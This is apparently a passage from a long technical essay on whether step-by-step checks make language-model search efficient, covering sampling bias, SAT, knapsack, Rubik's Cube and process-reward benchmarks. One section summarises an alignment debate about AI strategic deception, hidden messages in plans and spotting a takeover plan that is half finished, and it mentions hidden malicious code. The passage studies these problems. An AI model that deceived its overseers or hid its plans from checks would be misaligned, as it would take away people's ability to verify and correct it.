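The favoured string comes up almost twice as often as it should, and never more than twice as often, however long the strings are. For strings of twenty symbols, it appears about once in 524,000 searches instead of once in 1.05 million, a difference no user would notice. The proposition shows that the distribution is wrong, but the error in this example is small.

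For other properties, stepwise sampling returns some good strings far too often. Suppose a string of twenty symbols, each 0 or 1, is good if it begins with 0 or if it is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. There are $2^{19} + 1 = 524{,}289$ good strings, and whole-output sampling returns each equally often. Stepwise sampling accepts either first symbol, so it starts with a 1 half the time, and the check then allows only zeros. The single good string that begins with 1 therefore comes up in half of all searches, about 262,000 times as often as under whole-output sampling.

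The size of the error follows from a short formula. For a good output $y$, let $a_k$ be the chance that a fresh step passes the check after the first $k-1$ steps of $y$. Whole-output sampling divides the generator's probability for $y$ by $P$, while stepwise sampling divides it by $a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_n$. So stepwise sampling returns $y$ too often by the factor

$$\frac{P}{a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_n}.$$

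If every live prefix of a given length has the same chance of a good next step, as in the twenty-line proof, this factor is 1 and there is no distortion. If the chances differ, the procedure returns too many outputs whose prefixes were hard to continue.

This distortion doesn't matter to someone who needs only one valid proof, but it can still matter in other searches for a single output if the generator's probabilities reflect something the check doesn't test, such as whether a program that passes its tests is readable. In the last example, half of all searches end with a string that the generator would write about once in a million tries. Removing the distortion requires calibrated scores, whereas whole-output sampling needs no scores.

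### Whether learning needs step-by-step feedback

The strongest theoretical result in favour of outcome checks concerns learning. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from recorded attempts that carry only a total score with learning from attempts that carry a score for every step. They show that, under standard assumptions, the extra data needed with only total scores grows as a power of the number of steps, $H$, and not exponentially.

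Their method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to any algorithm that expects them. For a given policy (a rule for choosing actions), the error in its predicted total reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

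$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation to how often the recorded attempts did.

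The method would fail if errors in the reward function could cancel, because a function that scored early steps too high and later steps too low could still match the totals. Jia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that what happens after a situation doesn't depend on how the learner reached it. Many different beginnings then lead into the same situation and combine with many different endings. If the errors in the beginnings varied, no set of endings could cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong. The researchers conclude that any gap seen in practice likely reflects "algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties".

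The result doesn't settle how much work a search takes, because the bound counts recorded attempts and takes the coverage $C$ as given. When a language model writes text, the situation at each token is the entire prefix, and two different prefixes never merge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case $C$ essentially becomes the coverage of whole outputs. For the twenty-line proof, that is the sequence-level coefficient of $10^{20}$ found earlier, so $C$ still grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

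The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. A search for a valid proof doesn't fit this assumption, because one bad line makes the whole proof invalid. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares the two cases. When rewards are summed, learning from totals needs about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, one factor of $H$ more than the known lower bound for learning from step rewards. When success requires every step to succeed, some problems provably need a number of attempts proportional to $2^H$, even when $C$ is at most 2.

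A version of Simon's safe with $H$ two-way switches instead of dials shows why. Random attempts try both positions of every switch equally often, so the coverage of single actions is excellent, but the safe almost never opens. With twenty switches, Ren and Xie's bound requires more than 262,000 labelled attempts to bring the average shortfall below one eighth. If each switch clicked when set correctly, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

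A learner that chooses its own attempts faces similar limits. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that such a learner can learn efficiently from outcome feedback under suitable coverage conditions. They also construct a two-step problem, with rewards that depend on $d$ hidden numbers, where the number of attempts needed is exponential in $d$ with outcome feedback but only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ with step feedback.

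Advocates of step checks can also use the positive theorem of Jia and colleagues, because its method produces a scorer for individual steps from outcome labels alone. Where the assumptions hold, a developer could build a step check this way without paying anyone to label steps.

### Running searches in parallel

Whole-output sampling is easy to spread over many machines because no attempt depends on another. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, call this "embarrassingly parallel". They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and then judge its own solutions repeatedly. On one competition problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one was correct. The correct solution received an average score of 0.98, and that wrong answer received 0.36.

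The final check in that experiment was itself a language model, and it gave another wrong answer a score of 0.76. So a searcher who has no exact final test still relies on a learned check, even when checking only finished outputs. Still, Zhao and colleagues found that, among problems with at least one correct candidate, the checker's accuracy rose with the number of candidates. They explain this by the greater chance that one of the correct solutions is also clearly written.

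Parallel sampling shortens the wait without reducing the total work. For ten steps at $p = 0.9$, eleven machines writing one output each have a 99% chance of producing at least one good output in the time it takes to write ten steps. For 100 steps, the same chance requires about 173,000 machines. A stepwise searcher can also use machines in parallel, by drawing several candidates for each step and keeping one that passes. With a flawless check, four candidates per step give a 99% chance of completing all 100 steps without a redraw. However, stepwise search has to wait for a check after every step, which matters if checks are slow.

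### Paying for the checker

A step checker also has to be built before it can be used. Rohatgi and colleagues, who develop methods for searching with step checks, write that the benefits are "far from apparent" once one accounts for the effort of learning a good checker. Most of that effort goes into labeling. According to the survey of process reward models, training a step checker requires a label for every intermediate step, while an outcome checker needs one label per solution. The training itself takes little computation by comparison. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that fine-tuning one step checker on human judgments took about 0.001% of the computation used to pre-train the underlying model.

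Developers have responded by deriving step labels from outcomes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two such methods. Math-Shepherd completes a solution several times from a given step and uses the results to label the step, while PRIME learns step rewards directly from outcome labels. These step labels are cheaper but less reliable, and *FreePRM* (2025) warns that their noise can make the trained scorer worse.

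Training on final verdicts can also teach a model to find the step where a solution went wrong. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding models only for judging whether a whole attempt succeeded made them more accurate at locating the first error. On agent tasks, the average gains for three models were between 2.5 and 5.4 points. The paper found the effect weaker there than in mathematics because agents often fail by leaving something out, which leaves no single step clearly wrong.

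Whether a step checker is worth building depends on how many searches will use it. Suppose building one takes as much compute as a billion step draws, and running it takes none. At $p = 0.9$ and 100 steps, the checker saves about 3.8 million draws per search, so recovering the compute used to build it takes about 270 searches. At ten steps, it saves fewer than 18 draws per search, so recovering that compute takes about 57 million searches.

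## The case that step checks move the difficulty instead of removing it

Sceptics object that comparing 200 draws with $2 \times 10^{21}$ leaves out the work of checking. To accept a prefix exactly when it is live, a check must determine whether any of the prefix's many continuations is good. The stepwise searcher may therefore make few draws only because the search happens inside the check.

### Building a solution from yes-or-no answers

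The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula joins variables, each true or false, with "and", "or" and "not", and the task is to find values that make the whole formula true. Take this formula in three variables:

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or not } c).$$

Suppose an assistant can say at once whether a partly filled-in formula still has a solution. The searcher asks four questions:

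1. Does the formula have a solution? Yes.
2. Does it have one with $a$ true? No, because $c$ would then have to be both true and false. So $a$ is false.
3. With $a$ false, does it have one with $b$ true? Yes.
4. With $a$ false and $b$ true, does it have one with $c$ true? Yes.

For a formula with $n$ variables, the searcher can work out a solution from the answers to $n+1$ questions about whether one exists. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use this idea to show that finding a solution is not much harder than deciding whether there is one. They follow the usual convention for such proofs and count each answer as one unit of time, however long it takes to compute. No known method answers these questions quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the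 class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The assistant in this example is an exact step check, with each variable as a step. If there are $k$ options at each of $n$ steps, trying every option against the check finds a solution in at most $k \times n$ checks, as Botta and colleagues observed. So if the fastest possible search takes time $T$, the average time $t$ per check must satisfy

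$$t \ge \frac{T}{k \times n}.$$

Suppose a problem has two options at each of a hundred steps, and the fastest way to solve it takes a year of computing. An exact check then takes at least 44 hours on average.

This bound applies to the fastest search, not to sampling whole outputs. Searching with an exact check can still be exponentially faster than sampling, but anyone who has a fast exact check already has a fast way to solve the problem, so the problem was hard only for blind sampling.

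Conversely, for many problems, a fast search gives a fast exact check. These problems are self-reducible, meaning that once part of the solution is in place, finding the rest is a smaller problem of the same kind. For example, setting $a$ to false in the formula above leaves a formula in $b$ and $c$ alone. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) traces the concept to Schnorr in 1976. The definition in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) requires that the problem determine the length of its solutions, that a fast program can test a finished solution, and that another fast program can turn a problem and the beginning of a solution into a smaller problem whose solutions are the possible endings. One can then check a prefix by running the search on the smaller problem and seeing whether it finds a solution.

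Without self-reducibility, the exact check can be much harder than the search. Suppose a string is good if it begins with 0, or if it is a 1 followed by a solution to some difficult SAT formula. Finding a good string is easy, because any string that begins with 0 works. But deciding whether the prefix "1" can be extended to a good string means deciding whether the formula has a solution.

### Calibrated scores are as hard as sampling

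Suppose the generator picks every symbol with equal probability. The value of a prefix is then the share of its completions that are good, so computing a calibrated score means counting good completions. *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) proves that, for self-reducible problems, a fast method for estimating the number of solutions to within a small percentage gives a fast method for sampling solutions almost uniformly, and vice versa.

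An algorithm can use counts to sample a solution by estimating how many solutions begin with each possible symbol, picking a symbol in proportion to those counts, and repeating for the next symbol. It can also use samples to count solutions. It draws many solutions, measures the share that begin with a common first symbol, fixes that symbol, and repeats for the next one. If the shares for a three-symbol problem are $1/2$, $2/3$ and $1/2$, their product is $1/6$, so one particular solution makes up a sixth of the total and there are six solutions. *Generating graphs randomly* (2022) describes the same multiplication for networks, where removing links one at a time gives the sequence of smaller problems.

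The percentage accuracy is essential, but it is hard to get by completing a prefix many times, as Math-Shepherd does. In the twenty-line proof, a prefix with a good first line has value $10^{-19}$, so it takes about $10^{19}$ completions on average to get one success. That completion is itself a valid proof, so the search ends before the check has approved its first line. This way of scoring is practical only for problems that the generator already solves fairly often.

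A live-or-dead check can also be fast when computing a calibrated score is infeasible. *Self-reducible with easy decision version counting problems admit additive error approximation* (2016) studies counting problems for which it is easy to tell whether any solution exists. A fast method can estimate the share of candidates that are solutions to within, say, one percentage point. But a fast method that guaranteed a small error relative to the true share, for every problem in this class, would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP. When good outputs are rare, an estimate with an error of one percentage point is useless because it can't distinguish a share of $10^{-10}$ from zero.

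### A secret string and an exact sum

Botta and colleagues prove two lower bounds for searching without a step check, one based on missing information and the other on computation.

In the first task, a good output is a string of $D$ symbols, each 0 or 1, with an even number of ones. The searcher must return a good string that the generator could have produced. The generator picks each of the first $D-1$ symbols by tossing a fair coin. It then sets the last symbol to make the number of ones odd, unless the first $D-1$ symbols match a secret string, in which case it makes the number even. With $D = 3$ and the secret string 01, it can produce 001, 100 and 111, which are all bad, and 011, which is good.

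Asking this generator to continue a prefix shorter than $D-1$ symbols returns a coin toss, which gives no information about the secret. Asking it to continue a wrong prefix of $D-1$ symbols eliminates only that prefix. There are $2^{D-1}$ possible secrets, and the theorem gives $2^{D-1}$ as the minimum average number of calls for any algorithm. The true average is closer to half that, because trying the candidates in random order finds the secret about halfway through on average, but it grows just as fast. For strings of 21 symbols, the true average is about 524,000 calls.

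Botta and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that some tasks require a step check, but the check they define doesn't help with this task. It accepts a prefix if any continuation has an even number of ones, whether or not the generator could write that continuation, so every unfinished prefix passes. Stepwise sampling therefore almost always reaches a wrong prefix of $D-1$ symbols, where the generator keeps producing a last symbol that the check rejects. A useful check would have to accept only prefixes of the secret string, and whoever built it would already need to know the secret.

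The second task, the knapsack problem, involves no secret. Given a list of item weights and a target, the task is to select items whose weights add up to exactly the target. Checking a finished selection takes only addition, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Botta and colleagues write a selection as a string, with 1 for each item taken and 0 for each item left. Their generator can produce every string, so a fast method that always returned a correct one would solve every knapsack problem.

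For items weighing 5, 8, 11, 14 and 21 and a target of 43, the only solution is $8 + 14 + 21$. The searcher goes from lightest to heaviest, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each item, and an obvious step check rejects a prefix once the running total exceeds 43. The first four items weigh only 38 together, so all sixteen combinations of them pass. Fifteen of these are dead ends, but the searcher discovers this only at the last item. The check raises the chance of success from 1 in 32 to 1 in 16.

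A better check also rejects a prefix if the remaining items are too light to make up the shortfall. Seven of the sixteen selections still pass, and only one of them is live.

An exact check needs a list of every total that the remaining items can make. With one item left the totals are 0 and 21, so a prefix is live only if its own total is 43 or 22. With two items left there are four totals, and with three there are eight. Since the list can double with every item, making it for a hundred items can take as much work as trying every selection.

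If the weights are small whole numbers, many combinations of items have the same total, and the list never needs more than one entry for each whole number up to the target. A hundred items and a target of 100,000 need a table of about ten million entries, which a computer can fill in quickly. Computer scientists therefore call the knapsack problem weakly NP-hard, meaning that it is hard only when the numbers are large. The computer can also use the table to find a solution, so the exact check and the search are easy in the same cases.

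### When small conditions add up to an easy check

Simon's defective safe is easy to open because the correct setting of each dial doesn't depend on the others. The property consists of ten separate conditions, one per step, and meeting one never makes another harder to meet. So once the earlier dials have passed, checking the current dial is enough to tell exactly whether the whole prefix is correct.

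A proof checker can test each line of a proof as soon as it is complete, but valid lines may still not lead to the theorem, as with the detour in the twenty-line proof.

Parity, the property of having an even number of ones, is at the other extreme. If fair coin tosses produce the string, every unfinished prefix has value exactly $1/2$, so even a perfectly accurate score gives no guidance until the last symbol.

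However, whether a property is local or global doesn't determine how hard it is to check. A SAT formula is a list of small conditions joined by "and", yet the problem remains NP-complete even when each condition involves only three variables. The difficulty arises because the conditions share variables. In the example above, setting $a$ to true satisfies the first condition but makes the other two incompatible.

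Global properties can also be easy to search for. Suppose a string of 200 symbols must satisfy 66 independent parity conditions, each on a different selection of its symbols. Only about one string in $7 \times 10^{19}$ is good. But the conditions are linear equations, so the school method for simultaneous equations finds a good string almost at once. The same method decides exactly whether a prefix is live.

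### Is checking easier than making?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about the broader question of whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that people get the idea that it is from NP, a class restricted to problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

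A critic in the comments replied that a buyer doesn't have to judge every case. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high, and gets one too close to six inches to measure, can ask for a taller one. Someone who gets a program that is hard to judge can likewise send it back. Another commenter would require the author to supply a proof with the program, and would reject any proof that is too hard to check. This helps with another example from the thread, the product of two primes, which is easy to make but hard to recognise without factoring it. If the maker supplies the two primes, anyone can check the number quickly.

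For a step check, this advice means rejecting every prefix whose status is unclear. That works for the strings that may begin either with 0 or with 1 followed by a SAT solution. A check that rejects every string starting with 1 loses some good strings, but the search still succeeds immediately by starting with 0. The advice doesn't work when the task is to solve the formula itself, because every path to a solution may pass through unclear prefixes.

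A defender of the post answered that the real difficulty comes from adversaries. A programmer can stick to cases he understands, while a checker has to handle whatever arrives, including work designed to fool him. Sending back doubtful work doesn't help if the flawed work looks fine. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake.

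The critic granted that an attacker can focus on hiding one flaw while the people looking for it have to search everywhere. But once someone points out a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, and the critic asked for a case where they can't. The defender replied that people would rarely notice the examples that are hard to verify, so failing to see them is weak evidence that they are rare. The critic answered that people can look for problems that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred to notice, and can settle disputes about security by carrying out the attack. The critic had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick soon after someone pointed it out.

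Both can be right, because they have different tasks in mind. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out resembles testing a solution to a problem in NP. Confirming that no flaw exists means ruling out every possible flaw, and there may be no short proof of that. One commenter compares looking for a secret message in a plan to this second task. The same commenter suggests that deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world may be harder still, perhaps as hard as the problems in PSPACE, which include working out who wins certain games. A step check has to answer this kind of question because it judges a prefix.

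### Properties with no agreed test

Honesty in an AI system is harder to handle than these mathematical properties because it has no accepted test. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth contrasts his view with one he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that checking solutions is generally easy, so people can safely delegate alignment research to AI systems. Several commenters reject this account of Christiano's view. One accepts that checking a solution is easier than making one, but not that checking is easy.

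Wentworth's argument in the comments needs only one property that a system must have to be safe and that people can't verify. If such a property exists, people can't safely delegate building the system. His candidates include the absence of strategic deception, in which a system misleads people to get what it wants. An opponent replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. Each detection gives evidence about the system and its training, which developers can then change. Another participant objected that such evidence can look reassuring right up to a disaster. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike writes that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including alignment research.

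The relative claim is enough to justify a search, where a check only has to save more work than it takes. Showing that a powerful system is safe requires more, because a check can be far easier than building the system and still miss a flaw that makes it unsafe.

Step checks are also hard to assess without an agreed test. To measure how often a check wrongly accepts or rejects a step, researchers need to know which steps were good. For honesty, they know this only in special cases, such as when they planted the lie themselves.

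Even a property made up of separate local conditions may provide no step check. A comment under Wentworth's post gives the example of a hundred workers building a product that works only if all of them do their parts correctly. If the product fails, a worker who built one connector can't tell whether he was at fault. If each worker has an independent 99% chance of getting his part right, the product fails 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that any given worker was at fault only from 1% to about 1.6%. The product has the same structure as Simon's safe, but there is no click to show that an individual part is right.

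### Partial checks that take little work

Advocates of step checks can accept all the theorems and reply that a searcher seldom needs an exact check. Many fields already have a partial one that takes little computation. A type checker rejects code with errors such as multiplying a number by a name. A proof assistant, which is software that checks formal proofs, rejects a line that doesn't follow from earlier ones. The rules of chess allow White only 20 first moves out of the 4,032 ways to choose a starting square and a different destination. None of these checks decides whether a prefix is live, but each removes many bad steps without doing the search.

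NP-hardness is also a worst-case property, and the problems people meet in practice may have structure that makes them easier. Rohatgi and colleagues note that approximate values may be tractable even where exact ones are not.

In the knapsack problem, an approximate check can be easy when the exact one is hard. With a hundred items whose weights have thirty digits, a table with an entry for every whole number up to the target would be impossibly large. Instead, we can divide the target into 10,000 equal units and round each weight to the nearest unit. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a unit, so it changes the total by at most 50 units. We then need a table of only about a million entries to check whether the remaining items can bring the rounded total to within 50 units of the target. This check never rejects a live prefix, and every prefix it accepts has a completion whose true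 weight is within 100 units, or 1%, of the target.

The approximate check may be enough for someone loading a lorry, who can accept a total within 1% of the target, but it helps very little when the total must be exact. If the weights are similar and the target is half their sum, about one random selection in twelve already falls within 1% of the target, so the check still leaves about a twelfth of all selections to search.

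## Does the check turn away good partial outputs?

The rounded knapsack check is necessary, meaning that it never rejects a live selection. Checks learned from examples rarely have that guarantee. How much harm a false rejection does depends mostly on whether the check repeats the mistake when the same step comes up again.

### A delay or a permanent loss

Suppose the error is transient, meaning that the check errs afresh each time, so a good step that fails now may pass on the next draw. If the check always refuses bad steps, each draw gets through with probability $p(1-\beta)$, and the average cost of a step rises from $1/p$ to

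$$\frac{1}{p} \times \frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

For the twenty-line proof, a check that rejects one good line in ten raises the average from 200 line draws to about 222, and one that rejects nine in ten raises it to only 2,000. The factor $1/(1-\beta)$ does not depend on the output's length, so the saving is still exponential despite transient errors.

A persistent error is one where the check rejects the same good prefix every time. Redrawing can't help then, and neither can starting over. If only one sequence of steps leads to a good output, every prefix along it has to get past the check. With independent errors at different steps, the chance of that is

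$$(1-\beta)^n.$$

With 100 steps, the chance that the search can succeed at all, however many draws it makes, is about 0.37 at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.006 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.00003 at $\beta = 0.1$. Keeping that chance at 0.9 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.001 or less. So the chance of success can shrink exponentially with the number of steps, even though step checks avoid the need for exponentially many draws.

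A persistent error is easy to work around in Simon's safe. If one dial never clicks, the person can set the other nine by ear and then try the handle at each of that dial's hundred settings. But in a proof, the later lines build on the missing one, so the searcher can't fill them in first.

### When there are other ways through

Persistent errors matter less when a prefix has several live continuations, because the searcher can take one that the check accepts. Suppose each live prefix has $g$ live continuations on average, and the check permanently rejects each one independently with probability $\beta$. One live prefix then leads to an average of $g(1-\beta)$ accepted live prefixes after one step and $[g(1-\beta)]^k$ after $k$ steps.

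This is a branching process, the same model used to study the survival of family names. If $g(1-\beta)$ is below 1, the average number of surviving paths shrinks exponentially, and long outputs almost never survive. If it is above 1, the average grows, but all the paths can still die out early by chance.

The risk is easy to work out when every live prefix has exactly two live continuations. Let $q$ be the probability that the check eventually blocks every path from a given live prefix. A continuation is useless if the check rejects it, or if the check accepts it and then blocks everything beyond it. Both continuations have to be useless, so

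$$q = \bigl(\beta + (1-\beta)\,q\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } \beta < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The probability of extinction is about 1% at $\beta = 0.1$, 18% at 0.3 and 44% at 0.4. At $\beta = 0.5$, $g(1-\beta)$ is exactly 1 and extinction is eventually certain, but at least one path still lasts 100 steps about 4% of the time.

However, a search can miss an accepted path that exists. Stepwise rejection sampling follows a single path, and it gets stuck if the check rejects every live continuation of the current prefix. If each prefix has exactly $g$ live continuations, this happens with probability $\beta^g$ at each step, so the procedure completes an output with probability $(1-\beta^g)^n$. For $g = 2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 steps, that probability is only 0.37, even though an accepted path exists about 99% of the time. With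 three live continuations, it is 0.90. A searcher who backtracks or starts over when stuck can find an accepted path in most of the cases where a single attempt misses one.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic. If the check rejects both continuations of a prefix whenever it rejects one, perhaps because it misjudges something they share, the threshold stays the same but the probability of extinction at $\beta = 0.1$ rises from about 1% to 11%. And if every good output needs the same unusual step and the check rejects that step, the search fails however many alternative paths there are.

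### Puzzles that require a detour

Some checks reject good prefixes because they reward visible progress, while the path to the goal includes apparent setbacks. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if a solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. The dials of Simon's safe are serializable in any order. For Rubik's Cube, the natural subgoals are to put each piece in its place, but Korf found that every published solution disturbs solved pieces, at least temporarily. A check that forbids this would reject all of those solutions.

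A milder check might allow some disturbance as long as an overall measure of progress improves. Korf tested four such measures on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has 3,674,160 positions, few enough for a program to find each one's exact distance from the solved cube. That distance averages 8.76 moves and is at most 11. One measure counted the pieces in the correct position and orientation, and another added up the moves each piece would need alone. None of the four had any positive correlation with closeness to the goal. For nearly every score, the average distance was within 10% of 8.76, and the positions with the best scores were farther from solved than average.

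Korf points out that the subgoal "get one move closer to the solution" never needs undoing. But the only known ways to recognise such a move were brute-force search and a table of all positions, so making this check would mean doing the whole search.

His remedy was to check less often. A macro is a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb solved pieces but restores them by the end and puts one more in place. A solver that checks only at the end of each macro can reject any loss of earlier progress without blocking the solution. The number of macros to store is a sum over the subgoals, while the number of positions is a product. Finding the macros takes about as long as solving one puzzle without them, and they then work for every starting position. The solutions can be longer than necessary, by at most a factor equal to the number of subgoals. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*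 (2021) later trained a model to propose subgoals several moves ahead, and found this efficient on Rubik's Cube, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and proofs of inequalities.

Sometimes the problem is the choice of subgoals. To build a tower with block A on B and B on C, a solver that first puts A on B has to take it off again before moving B. Korf notes that adding a subgoal for the bottom block and building upwards removes the conflict. Rubik's Cube may also be an unusually awkward case. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner use a blind search, which has no measure of progress, both to order the goals of standard planning problems and to achieve them one at a time.

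A check can also be designed so that it never rejects a partial output that could still succeed. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used tables of the exact number of moves needed to solve some of the pieces. Solving the whole cube takes at least that many. If a search allows 18 moves and has used 10, it can abandon any position where the table gives nine or more. It still explores many positions that can't be solved within the limit. This method produced the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, with a median of about 18 moves.

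### Choosing how strict to be

Most learned step checks give each step a score and reject it if the score falls below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold stops more bad steps but also more good ones. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) lowers each score by half of its estimated uncertainty. A step with a score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.25 drops to about 0.48, which would fail a threshold of 0.5. This catches more bad steps, but it can also reject good steps of an unfamiliar kind, because their uncertainty can be just as high.

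The right threshold depends on how many good paths there are. Suppose a strict setting permanently rejects 5% of good steps and a loose one rejects 0.1%. If an output of 100 steps has only one good path, that path passes the strict setting 0.6% of the time and the loose one 90% of the time. The loose setting will let more bad steps through, but a searcher with a whole-output check can discard the resulting failures and try again. Trying again can't recover a good path that the step check has rejected. If there are many good continuations, the strict setting does little more than delay the search.

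Botta and colleagues found that a more lenient check worked better in an experiment where the language model CodeLlama wrote test cases for a short program. A learned check scored each prefix between 0 and 1, and a low score made the procedure backtrack a few tokens, at most four times per output. Lowering the rejection threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct from 67.6% to 71.4%. When the model sampled more randomly, the share rose from 33.4% to 44.0%. In a third comparison, the gain could have been due to chance. They think leniency helps because a procedure with only four corrections shouldn't use them on doubtful cases. This reason is separate from the risk of closing off the only path to a good output.

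### Running the check along outputs known to be good

The most direct way to find false rejections is to run the step check on every prefix of finished outputs known to be good, where any rejection is an error. Repeating the check on a rejected prefix shows whether the error is persistent. Long outputs make the test more demanding because every prefix must pass. If 300 good outputs of 100 steps each all pass, we can be 95% confident that the check rejects fewer than about 1% of such outputs, or roughly one good step in 10,000.

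In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this test possible for mathematics by having experts mark the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions written by language models. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on uPRM, a step check they trained without human labels. The table gives the share of fully correct solutions in which each check accepted every step. GSM8K contains school problems and OlympiadBench contains competition problems.

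| Step check | Accepted, GSM8K | Accepted, OlympiadBench | Implied $\beta$ per step, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B (2024) | 82.9% | 31.9% | 12% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (2024) | 91.7% | 71.1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (2024) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| uPRM (2026) | 89% | 55% | 7% |

The last column gives $\beta$, solved from $(1-\beta)^n$ with $n = 8.7$, the average number of steps in the correct OlympiadBench solutions. These values are rough because the solutions differ in length and the errors are probably not independent. At the estimated rates, even the best of these checks would pass a correct 100-step solution only about one time in five.

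The check rejects some correct steps partly because its threshold was set on easier problems. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for the Skywork check on GSM8K. When they chose it to suit the harder OlympiadBench instead, the share of correct solutions that the check accepted rose from 31.9% to 48.1%. The check also became slightly better at locating the first error in flawed solutions, because it stopped less often at a correct step before reaching the error.

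Training labels can also cause false rejections. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that methods like Math-Shepherd, which label steps from completions, give a correct step a low label if the generator goes wrong later. If a correct prefix has value $1/10$ and the method tries eight completions, all eight fail 43% of the time. A check trained on such labels can learn to consistently reject good steps that are hard to continue from.

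Two checks can have similar F1 scores even if one rejects far more correct solutions. Papers that use ProcessBench, including *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), report an F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions the check accepts and the share of flawed solutions whose first error it finds. On OlympiadBench, the Qwen check in the table scores 50.7 and accepts 87% of correct solutions, while the language model GPT-4o, prompted to criticise each solution, scores 51.4 and accepts 58%.

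The test also depends on what counts as good. On Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems, 51.8% of the solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step. A perfect check of each step's correctness would reject all of these. That suits someone who wants a valid argument, but for someone who wants only the answer, the check would reject more than half of the good solutions. The tested solutions are also a biased sample, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions on which the experts couldn't agree. Those may well be the hardest to check step by step.

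When no good outputs are available, the searcher can continue some of the rejected prefixes and see whether any succeed. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for beam search, which extends several prefixes at once and keeps only those with the highest scores. They completed each candidate prefix up to sixteen times and counted it as live if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator had produced live prefixes and the scorer had discarded all of them at some step. This test can mislabel prefixes. If a prefix has a 1% chance of success, all sixteen completions will fail 85% of the time, and a flawed prefix can reach the right answer by luck.

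Yu and colleagues also compared this guided search with sampling whole outputs independently. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, the guided search solved 7.0 percentage points more problems when each method produced one finished output per problem. When each produced 32 and one correct output was enough, it solved 23.9 points fewer. This would happen if the check kept wrongly rejecting the same good prefixes, because further tries would meet the same wrong scores. Another possible cause is that outputs from a beam search can share a beginning, which makes them less varied. Choosing prefixes at random, with better odds for higher scores, gave misjudged prefixes another chance and raised the share of selections that kept at least one live prefix by between 1.6 and 11.8 points.

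## Does passing the check leave success within reach?

A more lenient check rejects fewer good steps but accepts more bad ones. If only the check on the finished output can reveal the resulting dead ends, even a small false acceptance rate can make the search exponentially long.

### How a small leak adds up

At a live prefix, a fresh step is good and passes the check with probability $p(1-\beta)$, and it is bad and passes with probability $(1-p)\alpha$. The acceptance rate is the sum of the two,

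$$a = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha,$$

and the share of accepted steps that are good is

$$s = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

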